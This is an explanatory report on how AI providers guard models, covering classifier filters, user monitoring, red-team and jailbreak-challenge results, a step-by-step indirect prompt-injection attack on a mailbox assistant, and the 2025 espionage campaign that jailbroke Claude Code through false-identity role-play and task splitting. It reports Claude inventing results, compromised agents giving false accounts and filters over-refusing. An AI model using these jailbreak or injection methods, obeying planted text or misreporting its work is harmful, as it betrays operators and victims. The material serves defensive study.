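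Brown and colleagues then built a monitor that judges users instead of single messages. It scores every message and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious from the user's history, however old. If it read only recent messages, an attacker could easily defeat it by sending enough harmless questions to push the earlier ones out of view. A second model then reads the selected messages and classifies the user as dangerous or not. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the monitor ranked a harmful user above a harmless one 86 per cent of the time, up from 71 per cent for single messages. With a smaller model, the figure rose only from 76 to 79 per cent. Attackers who mixed in many harmless questions could still greatly increase the number of false positives.

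False positives are a serious problem because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of the bookshop's 100,000 customers are trying to extract endings. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 80 offenders and 999 innocent customers, so more than nine in ten of the people it flagged would have done nothing wrong. Staff could review each case before closing an account, but they would then be reading the conversations of about a thousand honest customers.

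Customers lose privacy before anyone is flagged, because the monitor has to score everyone's messages and link them to a person. Questions to a bookshop can reveal a customer's illness, religion or politics. Keeping only the most suspicious messages reduces the amount of stored text, but those messages are also the most likely to embarrass the customer. Deleting records sooner protects customers better, though an attacker could then spread the questions over a longer period than the records cover. With a 30-day record, like the one Anthropic introduced for Fable 5, the monitor would not connect questions asked two months apart.

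Monitoring also depends on the attacker using the same account throughout. Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace all of an attacker's messages to one user, but acknowledge that attackers may switch accounts to prevent this. The provider can make switching harder by verifying identities, but this requires collecting even more personal information. Even then, it has no record of what a customer asks another company's model or a model running on her own laptop.

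## What do filters and monitoring add, and where do they fail?

A filter gives the operator another chance to stop a request that got past the model's training. It has to judge each exchange while the customer waits for a reply, whereas a monitor can look for patterns over weeks. The protection a filter adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the model and on how many harmless requests the operator is willing to block.

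### How a filter learns what to block

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of the same name. Each filter is a language model that Anthropic fine-tuned to judge whether text is harmful. The name refers to a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English about what to allow and block. A constitution for chemical weapons might allow explanations of school chemistry and block advice on purifying restricted chemicals. The bookshop's constitution could allow questions about characters and opening chapters and block anything that identifies a culprit.

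A filter needs many training examples, so the researchers had language models write them. They used a "helpful-only" model, which isn't trained to refuse, to write questions on every topic in the constitution, with both harmful and harmless answers. They translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks, and added harmless text so that the filter would learn what ordinary use looks like. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the filter.

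The input filter also learns to block attempts to set up a private code, because an output filter may be unable to read the coded answer. The output filter scores the reply as the model writes it. After *t* tokens, it estimates

*p*<sub>*t*</sub> = probability that the complete reply will be harmful, given its first *t* tokens

and the service stops the reply as soon as *p*<sub>*t*</sub> passes a threshold. If the bookshop's assistant writes "The person who took the diamond was", the estimate should jump before the name appears. The customer can therefore read the reply as it arrives, and the shop doesn't have to hold it back until it is complete.

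One mistakenly high score is enough to stop a harmless reply, even if all the other scores are low. To account for this in training, the researchers first graded the filter on its estimate at each token, then gradually switched to grading it on its highest estimate so far, which determines whether the service stops a reply.

### The prototype and the version for everyday use

Anthropic first had people attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that reward security researchers for finding flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a helpful-only model would give.

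None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Anthropic says the effort took more than 3,000 hours. Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours from usage logs (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They calibrated this estimate with the hours participants said they had worked, which may be too high.

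The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical for most businesses. The researchers then built another version with more rules about harmless content and smaller, cheaper models. They tested it on chemical-weapons questions with automatically generated jailbreaks. The attack success rate per prompt fell from 86 per cent with safety training alone to 4.4 per cent with the filters. The 4.4 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's announcement, while the paper reports only that the rate was below 5 per cent.

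This version refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant, so the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The filters also increased the computation needed to produce replies by 23.7 per cent.

The two sets of results describe different systems. Participants spent 3,000 hours attacking the prototype that refused almost half of all traffic. The fall to 4.4 per cent and the small rise in refusals come from the later version, which the participants never attacked in that programme.

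The starting figure of 86 per cent also depends on the choice of prompts, because the researchers kept only those that had drawn a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. They also tested a sample of prompts from the human programme on several combinations of safeguards. These attacks succeeded about 16 per cent of the time on the helpful-only model, 14 per cent with safety training, 2 per cent with the input filter added, and 0.5 per cent with both filters. The rate was probably low even without safeguards because participants had reworded the questions so heavily to get past the filters that the answers were often no longer harmful.

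That problem affected the winning reports too. Many of the best-scoring attacks paraphrased a question until it sounded innocent, or produced answers so long that they were bound to include some of the details the grader checked for. The researchers concluded that participants had mostly found weaknesses in the grading, and many high-scoring answers would have helped an attacker less than their scores indicated.

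One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a programming error. After the output filter flagged a reply, the software sometimes kept showing it for up to 128 more tokens. The filter had caught the model's harmful text, so the fault was in the software that delivered it. If the bookshop's website had the same error, those extra tokens would be enough to reveal the thief's name.

### The public challenge

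From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic then invited the public to try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants or teams did so in the last two, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Another used a method that Anthropic considered borderline, because it required substantial changes for some questions and supplying parts of the answer for the last one. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the four won $55,000 between them.

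The most successful strategies included encoding, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. All three are familiar, and the filters' training had included examples of many known techniques. A filter can evidently learn to recognise a type of attack and still miss some instances of it.

The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to test dangerous instructions to find out whether they were right. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it could have updated them once it noticed a successful method. But participants had only a week, and some real attackers can spend much longer.

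### Reading both sides of the conversation

Further tests revealed two weaknesses in this first generation of filters. In what *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls a reconstruction attack, the user scatters the pieces of a request through harmless text and has the model put them together. In output obfuscation, the user gets the model to disguise its reply. The bookshop's customer could ask the assistant to call each suspect by the name of a flower, and a filter that reads only the reply would not detect that "the tulip took it" names a suspect.

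Disguises like these tend to make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, when the researchers asked them normally. Its score fell to 32.3 per cent under one attack that combined fragments with a disguised reply and to 49 per cent under another.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, a single filter that reads the reply together with the message that prompted it, so it can work out who the tulip is. This filter was larger than the old output filter, and the system cost about 50 per cent more to run. To reduce the cost, the researchers had a small filter check everything and pass only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic, to a larger one. Many false alarms from the small filter were acceptable because each led to another check instead of a refusal.

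The final version replaces the small filter with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity of the model that is writing the reply. If **a** is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one token, the probe computes

*z* = **w** · **a** + *b*

The probe multiplies each number in **a** by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and gets a score that can be converted into a probability of harm. During training, the researchers averaged this score over 16 tokens so that a single alarming word would not be enough to flag a reply. The probe adds very little computation because the model has to produce **a** anyway. In the paper's example, based on Google's open-weight Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate filter needs about 8 billion.

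If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger filter reads the exchange and the system combines the two scores, with 55 per cent of the weight on the probe. In a December 2025 trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, about 5.5 per cent of the traffic passed the threshold. The trial was a shadow deployment, so the system recorded its decisions without acting on them.

The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. Cost covers only the filters and is relative to the first generation, which is set at 100.

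| Design | High-risk jailbreaks | Red-team queries | Cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1 per cent as much computing power as the model it guards, compared with 23.7 per cent for the 2025 filters. The improvement in security is less certain, because the final design's low rate of high-risk jailbreaks is based on a single one. If the design were no better than the first generation, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 in 198,000 queries. They would still have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time, assuming the finds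 are independent. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers guarded different models with different designs and changed some of the questions and rewards.

The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. But when the researchers rebuilt the first-generation design for the new comparison, it refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic. Against that baseline, the drop is about a third. The two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one.

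No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants hadn't found one for the two-filter design either, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions in a footnote that outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A failed search shows roughly how hard a universal jailbreak is to find at the testers' level of skill, so a more skilled team could still find one.

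### When one attack defeats two layers

The benefit of defence in depth depends on how often the layers fail on the same attack. Suppose that 5 per cent of attacks get past the bookshop's model and 5 per cent get past its filter. If the failures are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent.

Suppose a model fails on 5 per cent of attacks and a filter misses 5 per cent. If the failures are independent, the filter cuts successful attacks to a twentieth, or 0.25 per cent of all attempts. If the filter misses exactly the attacks that the model fails on, 5 per cent still get through and the filter adds nothing. The share that gets through is the model's failure rate multiplied by the filter's failure rate *on the attacks that get past the model*. If the filter misses half of those, 2.5 per cent get through, even though it misses only 5 per cent of attacks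 overall.

Even a modest relationship between the failures makes a big difference. When both failure rates are 5 per cent and ρ is the correlation between the failures, the share that gets past both is

0.0025 + 0.0475ρ

At a correlation of 0.2, attacks succeed 1.2 per cent of the time, nearly five times as often as a designer would expect from multiplying the two failure rates.

The model's failures and the filter's are likely to be correlated, because developers often build the filter from a model in the same family and may train both on similar examples. If those examples include little Zulu, both may fail on a request in Zulu. Even if the two layers fail independently on a random collection of prompts, an attacker can try thousands and keep the few that defeat both. If refusals from the model and the filter look different, an attacker can also tell which layer blocked a prompt and work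 on that one.

Developers can reduce the correlation between layers by making them less alike. In Anthropic's final system, the probe reads the model's internal activity, while the filter reads the text. On about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the filter's than the scores of two text filters of different sizes agreed with each other. All three were trained on the same kind of examples. Combining the probe with the small text filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two text filters, and it used less compute.

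Some safeguards, such as permissions on the assistant's tools, do not depend on how a message is worded, so their failures should have little to do with the model's failures. A better jailbreak would not cause a mistake in the permissions, although such a mistake could still expose other customers' orders.

### How many blocked requests are harmless?

A filter can catch almost every harmful request and still be wrong most of the times it blocks something. Imagine a service that receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest:

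- harmful requests blocked: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- harmless requests blocked: 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000

About 98 per cent of the blocked requests are harmless. For half of the blocks to be correct, the filter would have to block only about one in 10,000 harmless requests. The same imbalance affects monitors that look for dangerous users.

If a million people each sent one harmless request, a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.05 per cent, close to the refusal rate in Anthropic's 2025 trial, would wrongly block about 500 of them. At 44 per cent, the refusal rate of the prototype, it would block about 440,000. The trial figure counts all refusals, including any refusals of harmful requests, so the false-positive rate in the trial could be lower.

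An operator can reduce false positives by raising the threshold at which the filter acts, but the filter then misses more attacks. An average false-positive rate can also hide which users are affected most. If a chemistry filter wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of all traffic, most users may never notice, but a chemistry student could be blocked every day. That is probably why Sharma and colleagues measured refusals on chemistry questions separately.

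The harm a false positive does depends on what happens after the filter flags a message. Closing customers' accounts over 5,000 mistakes would be a scandal, but most customers won't notice if their messages are only sent for another check. The first-stage filter can therefore be cautious, as it is in Anthropic's later designs.

### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately built false positives into the design of Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. The cybersecurity filters sort requests into four categories, which Anthropic has described with examples.

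| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to "known good actors" |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
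| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, though some will be blocked by mistake |

The categories depend on how much a technique helps attackers compared with defenders. Anthropic accepts that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as methods for evading antivirus software, but blocks them because they help attackers much more. High-risk dual use includes the daily work of many security professionals, and whether that work is a crime depends only on who does it and whether they have permission.

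The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a slightly disguised harmful request may still be blocked. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and said it knew users would find the refusals frustrating.

Anthropic wants to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and to allow the discovery of those they can. This boundary will be particularly difficult to apply, because the input filter has to judge how hard a flaw is to find before Fable 5 has looked for it. Which flaws it should block also changes whenever another company releases a better model, even if users keep sending the same requests.

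When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5's service tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model. That model was originally Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) names Opus 5 as its replacement for biology questions. The bookshop could similarly send blocked messages to an older assistant that knows the stock but very few plots. The customer with pages missing from her copy could still arrange a replacement. Someone trying to find out who the thief is in *The Moonstone* would gain little, provided the older assistant really didn't know.

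Fallback therefore makes false positives less disruptive, but users need to know when it happens. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic at first did not disclose that it was reducing the quality of Fable 5's answers to requests about training advanced AI models. After researchers objected that they could no longer trust or properly test the model, the company began openly transferring these requests to Opus 4.8 instead. The article judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, even after the change.

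The biology filters were even stricter. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it thought the model could give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. It also argued that harmful and useful research can look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

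In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and had retrained the filter. In its tests, biology questions now triggered about 85 per cent fewer transfers to the weaker model, so most of these transfers at launch had involved questions that the company was later willing to let Fable 5 answer. Anthropic says the new filter still generally blocks dangerous and dual-use research, but it gives no attack success rates from before and after the change, so we can't tell whether the change also helped attackers.

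### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI uses many of the same layers for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, filters on the whole system, and later detection and "threat disruption", which it doesn't define. OpenAI had added filters that read the model's internal activity to GPT-5.6, an earlier model, but for Astra it put more of its new effort into training the model itself. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

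These figures can't be compared with the 4.4 per cent that Anthropic reported for its filters. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its jailbreak tests leave out the production safeguards and measure only the model's resistance. A filter might still have stopped some of the 8.5 per cent of attacks that Astra did not refuse, whereas Anthropic's 4.4 per cent had got past both the model and the filters. Multiplying the two figures to estimate how a combined system would perform would also be wrong, because they come from different attacks and the failures may be correlated.

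*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes OpenAI's earlier filters for dangerous biology as having two stages. A fast filter checks only whether the text concerns biology, and a second filter, which takes more compute, examines any text that does. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of a jailbreak. Checking for a topic is simpler, but it sends harmless biology text, such as students' homework, to the second stage, and it could miss a biology question disguised as something else.

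Astra's safeguards also depend on the account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company trained Astra to apply stricter limits for users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and that its monitoring systems use more context for these users. Astra can therefore answer a question about a piece of software on one account and refuse it on another. This gives OpenAI an option between doing nothing and closing an account, but an honest user flagged by mistake will get worse service and may not know why.

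### Patches, bans and verified access

A developer can change its safeguards after someone reports a jailbreak. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its filters should have stopped it from looking for, and the US government responded with an order that led Anthropic to suspend the model. By 30 June 2026, less than three weeks after the order, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The new filter also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

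The 99 per cent figure applies only to the reported technique. A patch may fail against a variation the developer didn't anticipate, and each new patch can add false positives or undo an earlier one. OpenAI runs regression tests, which repeat old attacks to check that the model still resists them. It also investigates new reports around the clock, and Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels at all hours. Anthropic has suggested that a developer could also investigate users who repeatedly trigger its filters.

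A developer can patch an attack only after learning of it. Researchers who want a reward will report the attacks they find, but criminals have good reason to keep theirs secret. Once the bookshop knows that customers are getting endings by naming suspects after flowers, it can retrain its filter within days, but some customers will already have learned the endings.

Account bans make it harder to find an attack. Testers sent about 53,000 queries for every high-risk jailbreak they found in Anthropic's first-generation filters. If most of an attacker's queries are blocked and the operator closes an account after 100 blocked messages, the same search could use up several hundred accounts. That is a serious obstacle if each account needs a verified identity or a payment card, but not if a new email address is enough. Bans do little to stop an attacker who has bought a working jailbreak and needs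 only a few messages.

Verified access addresses the case that filters handle worst, when an honest user and an attacker send the same words. The operator checks who someone is and what work they do, then relaxes some safeguards for them. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to selected cybersecurity partners, and its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to models with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI is opening Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

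These programmes take time to grow, and in the meantime false positives will affect qualified people who have not yet been admitted. A student, an independent researcher or a small hospital may also find it harder than a large company to prove a legitimate purpose. Verification establishes who opened the account, but a dishonest employee or a thief with the password may use it later. The thief may not need a jailbreak, because the operator has relaxed the filters for that account.

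## What changes when the model reads outside text and uses tools?

A chatbot's answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. An agent can act by itself, so a user who jailbreaks one gets actions as well as advice. An agent also reads web pages, documents and emails written by other people, who may be able to influence what it does. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in such text to get the agent to act on them.

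### How planted text becomes an action

Suppose the bookshop gives its assistant a mailbox. The assistant can search the shop's mail, look up orders and send messages, and staff ask it each morning to summarise what has arrived. An attack could go as follows:

1. An outsider emails the shop. The message looks like a question about a late delivery, but it also contains a passage telling any AI system that reads it to send the shop's recent orders to an outside address.
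2. An employee who knows nothing about this email asks for the morning summary.
3. The model writes a request to search the mailbox. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the new emails to the text the model is processing.
4. The model predicts what comes next from all of this text, including the system prompt, the employee's request and the emails. If the planted passage is convincing enough, the likeliest continuation is a request to look up the orders and send them.
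5. The software carries out the request with the assistant's own permissions. It has no record of which sentence led to it.
6. The model finishes the summary, which mentions a late delivery and nothing else.

Anyone can write to the mailbox, so the attacker doesn't have to break into it. The model may not refuse the request either. The shop might really want a list of orders sent, so training the model to refuse requests about poisons and malware gives it little reason to decline. The attacker only has to make the model treat an outsider's instruction as the shop's own.

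Researchers described this kind of attack soon after developers began connecting models to search engines and other software. In one demonstration from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake and colleagues, 2023), an instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article led a search application built on GPT-4 to look up a made-up code word, which brought in a second set of instructions. The attacker therefore needed to control only a small part of the page. The researchers also got instructions through in Base64 and as text in an image.

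### Why the boundary between instructions and data is weak

Developers mark where the system prompt, the user's message and a tool's results begin, but these markers are tokens in the same stream as the rest of the text. The model's tendency to treat the marked sections differently is learned, and it can fail on unfamiliar text.

Programmers largely solved the similar problem of SQL injection with parameterised queries. The programmer fixes the command in advance, and the database treats whatever a visitor types as a value, even if it looks like a command. A language model has no such step, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may therefore never fully solve prompt injection within the model, according to SuperAlign.

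Users often want a model to follow instructions in a document. An employee might ask an assistant to handle a warehouse email that asks for three addresses to be corrected. A programmer might ask an agent to fix the fault described in a bug report. A model that ignored every instruction in outside text could do neither job. Whether a sentence is an instruction or just data depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, and the model has to infer both from the text.

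### How often injections succeed

The largest public test of attacks that are hidden from the user is a three-week competition run by Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh start-up that tests AI systems for security flaws. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, in 41 scenarios where agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted message contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it.

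Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate was about 3.2 per cent. Participants could read the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The same 8,648 successes make up 12.8 per cent of the 67,634 attacks they submitted.

Participants in the competition had some advantages that attackers usually lack. They could read the whole conversation before writing the planted text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes Google's own tests, in which the attacker knows nothing about the conversation, so a planted email has to work across many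 different ones.

Some attack strategies transferred across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several families of models. NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped with the study, found that attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, while the reverse was much less common.

Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed, but by less than if each attempt were independent. In November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark broke through Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. Had the attempts been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 per cent. Evidently, the attacks fail in some scenarios however often they are repeated. The single-attempt rate is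 also nine times the same model's rate in the competition, so a rate is hard to interpret without a description of the attacks.

Newer models do better on Gray Swan's tests. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results Anthropic published in July 2026. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. They succeeded 16.5 per cent of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

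Google's models had caught up by the time Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker later in 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, gives the tracker's rates within 15 attacks as 2.3 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The highest rate was 94.3 per cent, for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The tracker may use different attacks from the July test, so the 2.3 per cent rate doesn't show that Argon is weaker than Opus 5.

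The gap between the best and worst models is proportionally even larger for a single attack. If the 15 attacks were independent, a rate of 94.3 per cent would mean about one success in every six attacks, and 2.3 per cent about one in 650. A business that self-hosts the Nvidia model would therefore have to rely almost entirely on protections outside the model.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to several of the companies it rates. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among Gray Swan's customers, and co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the conclusions. It also developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia, whose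 model then came last on prompt injection.

Other tests give very different results. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. By contrast, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If attackers could succeed in 2 per cent of such scenarios, a test of this size would find no successes about 7 per cent of the time. The protection around the model matters here too. VentureBeat reported that attackers had hijacked the browser agent based on Opus 4.8 about 31 per cent of the time before its safeguards engaged.

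### Do refusals carry over from chat to agents?

The user of an agent can also be the attacker, and the model then has to refuse harmful actions as well as harmful text. Developers first trained models to refuse in conversations, where any harm is in the reply. An agent can do harm with a mouse click or a completed web form, which that training may not have covered.

For example, a customer might ask the bookshop's assistant to email a friend about how *The Moonstone* ends. The assistant has learned from sample conversations not to give endings away in its replies, but it may still write the thief's name in the email. An output filter that checks only the replies shown to the customer would miss the name.

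Two 2024 studies found that models' refusals often did not carry over to tool use. The AgentHarm benchmark gave agents malicious multi-step tasks using tools. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, agents built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only limited resistance to basic jailbreaks. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar and colleagues tested 100 harmful behaviours on models as chatbots and as agents that controlled a web browser. Models that refused in chat often attempted the same behaviours in the browser. When people reworded the requests, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100 behaviours and an agent based on OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 63. These figures count attempts, so they don't measure how much of the harm the agents could have completed.

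Fixed tests of this kind can make agents look safer than they are, because real attackers adapt. Zou makes this criticism in *Current State of AI Agent Security* and offers Gray Swan's public competitions as an alternative. The Decoder reports that in one competition, held in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 participants launched 1.8 million attacks on agents, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every agent broke its own rules at least once. The competition combined direct attacks by the user with indirect injections, so the overall success rate of about 3.4 per cent doesn't measure refusals alone.

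Developers now test models separately in conversation and as agents. One of Anthropic's safety reports has a chapter on harmful requests in conversation and another on the malicious use of agents, including its coding agent, Claude Code. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more harmless ones. Training can evidently extend refusals to agents, but with the same kind of false positives that developers face in chat.

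### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

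The group first had to overcome Claude's refusals. Its members told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to the attack. The group's software also split each intrusion into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude.

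Claude did these jobs with tools, mostly ordinary open-source programs for security testing. The group connected these programs to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. With them, Claude could search for weaknesses, try stolen passwords and extract data from databases. A jailbroken chatbot without tools could have explained how to do these things, but the attackers would have had to do them themselves.

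People chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spends two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, though it does not name the signal that gave it away. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. After detecting it, Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities.

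Several layers of defense had failed by then. The account rules had let the group in, and the model's training had not stopped the group from deceiving it with a false identity. Any filter that judged each request separately would have had little evidence of an attack. Monitoring detected the campaign, but only after some intrusions had succeeded. Humans approved the campaign's actions at critical points, but those humans were the attackers. They also ran the tools, so Anthropic couldn't protect the victims by restricting what those tools could reach. Anthropic later improved its cybersecurity filters and began to develop earlier detection for autonomous attacks.

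Ars Technica reported in November 2025 that some outside security researchers doubted Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. Others objected that Anthropic had not published indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that defenders could use to look for the same attackers and check Anthropic's account. Anthropic's main evidence for autonomy is the speed of the requests and the large volume of data Claude processed compared with the text it wrote. People were not typing each request at that speed, but a simple script can also send thousands of requests, so the speed is weak evidence of how many of the decisions Claude made.

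Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check what it told them. These findings cast doubt mainly on how autonomously Claude acted. They do much less to weaken the evidence that the attackers got it past its refusals by telling it a false story and dividing the work into separate tasks.

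### Permissions, approval and sandboxes

An honest operator like the bookshop controls its assistant's tools, so it can limit the damage even when the model follows the wrong instruction. The oldest method is least privilege, giving each program only the access its job requires. For example, an assistant that answers questions about deliveries needs to look up individual orders but not export all of them.

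An attacker can steal data through an injection only if the agent reads untrusted text, has access to private information and can send something out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The shop can prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of the three, although other kinds of harm remain possible. An agent that can't send email may still leak information if it can open web pages, because it can include the information in the address it requests.

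Human approval adds a check before an action with serious consequences, such as a payment or a message to a new address. It works badly if the approver relies on the agent's description of the action. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may invent a plausible explanation for what it did, and that its record of actions is often too long for people to inspect properly. The approval screen should therefore show the real recipient and the attached files, taken directly from the software that will send them. Staff asked to approve 200 routine messages a day will probably stop reading them, so the shop should require approval only for the few actions that could do real damage.

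A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run code or open files without access to the rest of the system. The operator can block its internet connection or allow only listed websites, and keep passwords out of it. This can stop an injected instruction from deleting files elsewhere on the network, but it provides less protection once the agent's finished work leaves the sandbox. In some of the competition's scenarios, planted text told a coding agent to add a hidden security flaw to a program. A sandbox would not stop that flaw from reaching customers if nobody reviewed the code before release.

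### Stopping untrusted text from choosing actions

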